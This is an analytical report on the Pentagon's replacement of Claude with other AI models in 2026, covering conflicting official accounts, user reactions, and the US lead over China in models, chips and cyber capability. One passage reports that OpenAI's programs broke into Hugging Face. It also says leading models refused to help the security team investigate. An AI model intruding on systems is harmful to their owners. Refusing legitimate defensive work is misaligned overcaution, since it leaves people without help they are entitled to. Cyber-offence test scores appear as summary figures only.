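The officials may have been counting different things. Suppose the military had used Claude in 100 classified systems and replaced it in 98. If the other two handled a tenth of the work, one official could truthfully report 98 percent of systems and another 90 percent of the work. The share replaced could also be higher than the share deleted, because a team might send all its requests to ChatGPT but leave Claude installed until somebody had time to remove it.

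The numbers may instead be imprecise. Michael introduced his September figure with "I'd say", and he may have been repeating roughly what he had told Breitbart. The Pentagon has not published a list of the systems involved or said how many there were, so outsiders cannot recalculate the percentages.

#### The disagreement over Maven

Accounts conflict on whether Maven still used Anthropic's tools, and different ways of counting don't explain the conflict. In August, officials told the Times that the Pentagon had stopped all use of the tools in Maven. On September 10, Michael said that all the Maven and Palantir work had moved "months ago". But the BBC's sources said Claude was still in Maven in late September.

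One possible explanation is that Maven did not change everywhere at once. Different commands use it for different work, and the Marine Corps had ruled out using Claude in Maven six months earlier. A command with heavily customized workflows could have kept Claude after most others had switched, and a senior official in Washington might have considered that a minor detail. It is also possible that the BBC's sources meant workflows that Claude Code had helped build, which could remain in Maven after the model was removed.

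If neither explanation holds, one side was wrong. Michael spoke on the record and was in a position to know, but he had promised to meet a deadline and wanted to show that the military could do without Anthropic. The BBC's sources may have had more direct knowledge of the system, or may have known only part of it. The public evidence does not settle the matter, but most of Maven had probably moved by September, and a claim of complete removal before October is doubtful.

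#### Whether the Pentagon finished late

The Pentagon missed Hegseth's original six-month deadline, which ran out on August 27. It may have met the September 29 deadline that Davies set in April, since the BBC's report came out only six days later and the Pentagon may have taken a few days to confirm that it had finished. According to 정, the Pentagon had planned to remove everything by the end of August and finished about two months late because Claude was in so many systems. The delay looks shorter than that, because the BBC's report came out about five weeks after the end of August.

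Read literally, the October statement would mean that the NSA's trials of Mythos had also ended, but nobody appears to have reported this. The officials may have meant only Claude and the systems covered by the removal order.

None of the four accounts covers contractors' systems.

### What replaced Claude

The Pentagon immediately started looking for substitutes. Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* (2026) had reported in February, before the designation, that a senior administration official said rival models were "just behind" Claude in specialized government uses, which would complicate an abrupt switch. By March 7, xAI had permission to work on classified systems and the Pentagon was trying to get Google's models approved, Fortune (2026) reported. Ten days later, Michael said that the military had deployed OpenAI's models "in the last few weeks" and that Gemini would come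 next.

On May 1, the Pentagon signed agreements with seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, to put their AI systems on classified networks (Martin, 2026, *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic*). Michael called the agreements a "counterstatement" to the dispute with Anthropic in Defense One's *Pentagon will ‘never again’ rely on a single AI provider, official says* (2026). An agreement did not give users immediate access to a model. In May, classified networks still had too few of the chips that the newest versions of ChatGPT needed.

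The main change on unclassified networks came on August 31, when ChatGPT and Grok joined Gemini on GenAI.mil. All three are cleared for Impact Level 5, the Pentagon's security grade for sensitive but unclassified information. The military version of ChatGPT lets staff upload files, organize projects and build customized chatbots for repeated tasks such as filling out travel forms. The Pentagon expected staff to use it for planning, policy, logistics and administration.

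A senior official said in late September that more than two million people had used GenAI.mil in a single week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). That is about two-thirds of the people the Pentagon built the platform for. By this measure, the ban did not stop the military from adopting AI for everyday work.

The figure is much less useful for judging the loss of Claude, because most of these people had never had Claude on the platform. It also counts someone who tried a new chatbot once the same as someone who used it all day.

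### How users judged the change

In March, most of the staff and contractors Reuters interviewed did not want to give up Claude. One IT contractor said Claude "is the best" and that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. The contractor also said that career IT staff hated the decision because they "had finally gotten operators comfortable using AI".

An official told Reuters that staff were in some cases using tools such as Microsoft Excel for searches that Claude had previously done. A Pentagon technologist said that some colleagues were "slow-rolling" the replacement of Claude because they were still using it to build workflows. Others complied because, as one official put it, "no one wants to end their career over this". But another senior official said that developers should not depend on one tool anyway.

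These accounts come from the first weeks after the designation, when the losses were recent and the substitutes were barely in place. Reuters also sought out people affected by the order, who were more likely than the average employee to have relied on Claude.

By May, the Pentagon was describing a calmer reaction. Since early March, it had been asking 25 heavy users of its AI tools, in five military commands around the world, to try rival models on a platform separate from Maven. The senior official told Bloomberg that some had expected to prefer Anthropic, but that they had objected less than the Pentagon had feared.

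In September, Michael said that the transition had "been great". He said Maven users who had seen newer versions of ChatGPT liked it "a lot better than Anthropic" and found Grok "way faster than both of them".

There are good reasons to discount these claims. Michael had led the fight with Anthropic and was passing on other people's opinions to reporters. The comparison was probably also unfair to Claude. Michael had told senators in May that the Pentagon had stopped all updates to its copy of Claude, so users were likely comparing a newer ChatGPT with a Claude that was months old. Even if they did prefer ChatGPT, that may be weak evidence of how the two companies' current models compared. Grok's fast answers would help in an operation only if they were also right, and Michael did not mention accuracy.

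Michael had said in March that Claude was "particularly" good at coding. His September comments were about Maven, which people use to analyse intelligence, so they do not show that the Pentagon's programmers were as happy with the change.

Another official gave Vincent a much less positive account that same week. The official, who pays for Claude at home, said it does in 20 minutes what takes four hours on government systems. This is not strong evidence against the ban, because it does not compare Claude with ChatGPT.

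But most of the official's complaints were about the government's software. GenAI.mil did not let other programs send requests directly to its models, and the official could not use it inside an email inbox or build agents with it. A version of Claude with the same restrictions would have had many of the same problems. Some of the limits may have varied between users, because in July members of the GenAI.mil task force were teaching sailors in Hawaii to build AI agents.

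A third official, who was enthusiastic about GenAI.mil, refused to look at any work that the team had not run through AI at least once, in order to force people to learn a new skill. Orders like this also increase the number of users, whether or not the tools save time.

### What nobody has measured

No public test compares the military's work before and after it gave up Claude. The closest is the trial with 25 power users, but it started after the designation and measured which models people found most effective. The senior official would not share the trial's measurements or interim rankings, though the Pentagon was considering publishing the final evaluation.

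A useful test would have the same analysts process similar batches of intelligence reports, some batches with Claude and others with its replacement, and record the errors and hours for each. The versions compared would need to have been released at about the same time, because AI models improved quickly during 2026. A Pentagon team could have worked faster in October than in February and still been slower than it would have been with an up-to-date Claude.

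Saunders told Reuters that replacing the models would carry "a substantial cost", but there is no public figure for it. Reuters reported that Palantir's Maven-related contracts could be worth more than $1 billion, but that is not the cost of rebuilding the software. No one has shown that the changeover delayed a particular operation or caused a mistake in one, though the military would be unlikely to announce it if it had.

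No official figure more recent than the October statement appears to have become public by early December. If the statement is accurate, a win for Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit would not by itself bring Claude back to the Pentagon, because the department could still choose other suppliers.

In March, some officials and contractors considered removing Claude in a way that would let them return to it quickly. A contractor that stopped work when it got the stand-by message may still be able to return quickly, since its old prompts and programs could still be in place. The Pentagon's own teams have spent months rebuilding their prompts and programs around other models, and would have to redo much of that work to switch back.

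## What it meant for competition with China

The time a military spends changing AI models matters more when a rival is close behind. Almost everyone in the dispute cited China, but they drew opposite conclusions. Anthropic had argued in an essay about 2028 that America was already in a strong position and mainly needed to "avoid squandering our advantage". In May, Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks helped persuade Trump to scrap a draft order for a 90-day review of new models, partly because the review might help Chinese competitors, according to the Times article in The Philadelphia Inquirer.

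### Why critics thought the ban helped China

Some people in the Trump administration believed the United States led China in AI by about six months, and the critics' argument starts from that estimate. A lead in AI models helps the armed forces only if they and their suppliers use the leading models. A missile maker that takes four months to replace Claude and retest its software loses most of that lead rebuilding something it already had. The Air Force's reversal did further harm, because a contractor told to remove Claude in July and to keep it in August has good reason not to build anything ambitious on any American model.

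The United States also has so few leading AI companies that any one would be hard to do without. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counted three American companies at the frontier, against dozens of strong Chinese developers that take turns near the top.

Chris McGuire, who served under Biden and now works at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, told the Times that the administration's position on export controls was "incoherent". He said officials worried about competition from Chinese open models but had relaxed many of the measures that were holding Chinese AI back, while their harshest restrictions fell on Anthropic. He asked why the government's first use of such controls on AI was "to blast an American company" while it was "loosening export controls on China".

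The administration's record on chips supports him. It let Nvidia resume its chip sales to China in return for a share of the revenue. It also revoked a Biden-era rule that limited which countries could freely buy the most powerful chips, and its officials then disagreed about a replacement. Some American companies concluded that they could sell advanced chips to Chinese firms operating outside China.

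But McGuire was talking about the June order that briefly cut foreigners off from Mythos, not the Air Force's letters. His criticism is also partly out of date. Parekh (2026) reports in the newsletter *AI* that in November the government and American AI companies moved against three things Chinese developers had relied on: smuggled Nvidia chips, Nvidia chips rented in data centres just outside China, and the answers of American models, which Chinese companies used to train their own.

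The government's August review of new models looks like another case of stricter treatment at home. *China has subverted the AI race* (Cain, 2026) reports that officials met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta on August 4 to discuss a voluntary framework that would give the government 30 days to test a model before its release. Open models, including many Chinese ones, are exempt. An executive briefed on the policy told the Times that the exemption made no sense because open models can be just as dangerous.

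If American companies always waited the full 30 days and Chinese companies did not, the American lead in publicly available models could shrink by up to a month. The US government could hardly make Chinese companies submit their models before release. Releasing a model later does not slow development, however.

### The Pentagon's answer

Pentagon officials saw dependence on Anthropic as the greater weakness. In their view, a military that needs a supplier's permission is at a disadvantage against one that doesn't, even if the supplier's model is the best in the world. Michael made a version of this argument with his example of having 90 seconds to stop a Chinese hypersonic missile. Officials also said the ban had done the military little harm, because it still had immediate access to the most advanced AI systems. They cited a Gemini model that the Pentagon had integrated within four days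 of its commercial release.

An incident in July supports the worry about permission. After OpenAI's programs broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, Hugging Face's security team tried to use the most advanced American models to investigate. According to Cain, the models refused, since a model trained not to assist a break-in may also refuse to help investigate one. The team instead downloaded GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own machines.

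A military unit tracing a Chinese intrusion could face the same refusals. Cain described the problem as common to leading American models, so replacing Anthropic with OpenAI would not necessarily solve it. A version made for government users, as Claude Gov was, might solve it.

The claim that the Pentagon still had several frontier models is well supported. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place in October on the research group Epoch AI's capability index, and that Google's Gemini was closer to the top than at any time since February.

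The four-day example is weaker evidence, since Google was already a supplier and contractors have to test their own products after changing models.

### How far behind Chinese models are

Most estimates of the lead use open-weight models, which developers publish for anyone to download and run. Many of the best Chinese models are open-weight, while the leading American ones are closed.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures each open model's lag from the first day a public closed model reached the same score on a common index. On December 3, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on November 4, and it grows by a day every day until a better open model appears, so the result depends partly on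 when someone measures it.

Most other estimates of the gap are longer. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and put it about eight months behind the frontier. In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, released in June, was about as capable overall as an OpenAI model from the previous December. A Mozilla report in September put the gap at four months, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. In November, Dan Wang wrote in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* that American companies led by six to nine months.

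The critics' figure of six months is therefore reasonable, though Raschka's estimate is half that. All of these estimates compare public models, and companies may have had better private ones. The lead may also be growing. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reported in late November that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind as the United States tightened its restrictions.

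China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the difference in performance at about 3 percent, the lowest on record. That does not necessarily conflict with a lag of several months, because models get similar scores on tests that most of them have nearly mastered. On a set of graduate-level science questions, CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 91.4 percent and Anthropic's Mythos Preview at 92.9. On a private CAISI test of rewriting whole programs in another language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7 and Mythos Preview 80.1.

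The Pentagon could download an open-weight model and keep it for good, so that it never needed a supplier's permission. But by Raschka's figures, the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the closed frontier, so the military would lose about as much time as the critics feared losing to China.

### The gap in chips and computing capacity

The United States has a much larger lead in the hardware that companies need to train and run models. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) examines a site in Inner Mongolia owned by Huawei, China's biggest developer of AI chips. Cottier and Bye used satellite images to identify the cooling units on the buildings and estimated how much heat the units could remove, which showed roughly how much power the computers inside could use. They then used Huawei's sales over time to work out which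 chips probably filled the buildings.

They concluded that Horinger had the computing capacity of about 81,000 H100s, an Nvidia chip that researchers use as a common unit. The 90 percent range is wide, from 36,000 to 141,000. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world, has about 14 times as much capacity. Even at the top of the range, Horinger would have only about an eighth of Colossus 2's capacity.

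Part of the difference comes from the chips. Nvidia's B200 and B300 each do more than three times the work of the Huawei chip used in most of Horinger. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the site will grow to about 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028, still a small fraction of what Colossus 2 has now.

One data centre doesn't show a country's total computing capacity, and Cottier and Bye thought two others in China might match or slightly exceed Horinger. Wang estimated that the United States had about seven times China's total computing capacity. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expected Huawei to produce about one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia. China's total is probably larger than Huawei's output suggests because Chinese companies also use Nvidia chips.

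Chip sales therefore matter far more to the US lead than any decision about military software. The Council on Foreign Relations calculated that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026 would give the country more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. Chinese developers could then build much larger data centres and narrow the gap in AI models too.

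### What the Air Force's messages could have changed

The Air Force was deciding which American model its contractors could use. Its letters had no direct effect on how fast American companies improved their models or on how many chips China could get.

CAISI published its tests of GLM-5.2 in July, about a week before the Air Force wrote to the large contractors. The results give a rough idea of what a company would have lost by switching to that model. The scores are percentages, and higher is better.

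| Test | Claude Opus 4.8 | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting known flaws in the Chrome browser's code | 38.1 | 57.2 | 40.7 | 21.4 |
| Solving hacking puzzles | 48.4 | 65.6 | 70.5 | 39.3 |
| Rewriting programs in another language | 60.7 | 80.1 | 78.0 | 41.7 |
| Fixing reported problems in real software | 87.1 | 89.6 | 81.0 | 75.3 |

A contractor that moved from Opus 4.8 to GPT-5.5 would have had a model that did better on three of these four tests and beat the Chinese model on all four. The comparison leaves out Claude Fable 5, a newer model that Anthropic had made public again on July 1, so some companies may have given up more. It also leaves out the weeks engineers spent rewriting prompts and repeating tests, which hurt the contractors but did not help Chinese developers build anything.

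The exclusion could have affected the lead indirectly by slowing Anthropic's research, but there is little sign that it did. The company's Pentagon agreement was small compared with its revenue, and its Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score on Raschka's index in December.

The June export order was a more direct threat to the lead, because it covered some of the foreign engineers who had developed Mythos. Wang considered the ability to attract such people, including many from China, one of America's main advantages. Keeping engineers away from their own model could slow work on the next model and make foreign researchers less willing to come. The government lifted the order after 18 days, so it probably did little damage to research.

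### Cyber defence

A few months matter most in cyber defence, where the Pentagon and its contractors are trying to repair flaws before anyone else finds them. Chinese hackers had already broken into American communications networks, water systems and power grids during the Biden administration, in the Volt Typhoon and Salt Typhoon campaigns. Better models could help them break into more systems, and do so faster.

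Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found that GLM-5.2 trailed the best closed models by four to seven months on cyber tasks, down from the six to ten months it had measured for earlier open-weight models. By October, the best open model on Epoch AI's cyber index was GLM-5.3. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put its lag at six to seven months. The two groups used different tests, so their figures don't show that the gap widened again.

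American and British government testers also examined Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). They had it attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. On average it reached step 17, while the best American models reached 28.5. Kimi K3 finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. In a separate test with 41 flaws in Chrome's code, it never managed to run its own code on the target, while the best models did so on an average of 20 flaws.

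The simulated network had no active defenders and a planted way in, so these results do not show that Kimi K3 could break into Lockheed. The testers thought it could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had initial access. Many of the big manufacturers' small suppliers may have such networks, and a supplier can hold designs worth stealing.

For a contractor in that position, losing Mythos during the summer could have mattered. In CAISI's tests, Mythos was much better than GPT-5.5 at exploiting software flaws, though not at solving hacking puzzles. But the loss was probably limited to a few companies, because Anthropic had given Mythos to only about 150 organizations. The July instruction also stood for only about a month before the Air Force suspended it.

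### Companies' willingness to work with the military

The ban could do more lasting harm if it made AI companies reluctant to work with the Pentagon, as the trade associations that backed Anthropic had warned. Another developer might still sell the military its ordinary product but not build a special version like Claude Gov, or it might offer its newest model to commercial customers first. The military would then benefit less from any lead American companies had over China.

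So far, however, no other leading developer appears to have turned down military work because of the designation. Seven companies signed agreements for classified networks in May, two months after it. But if the country has only three companies at the frontier, as Gul counted, losing Anthropic would leave the Pentagon with two to choose from, and a similar dispute with OpenAI or Google would leave it depending on one supplier again.
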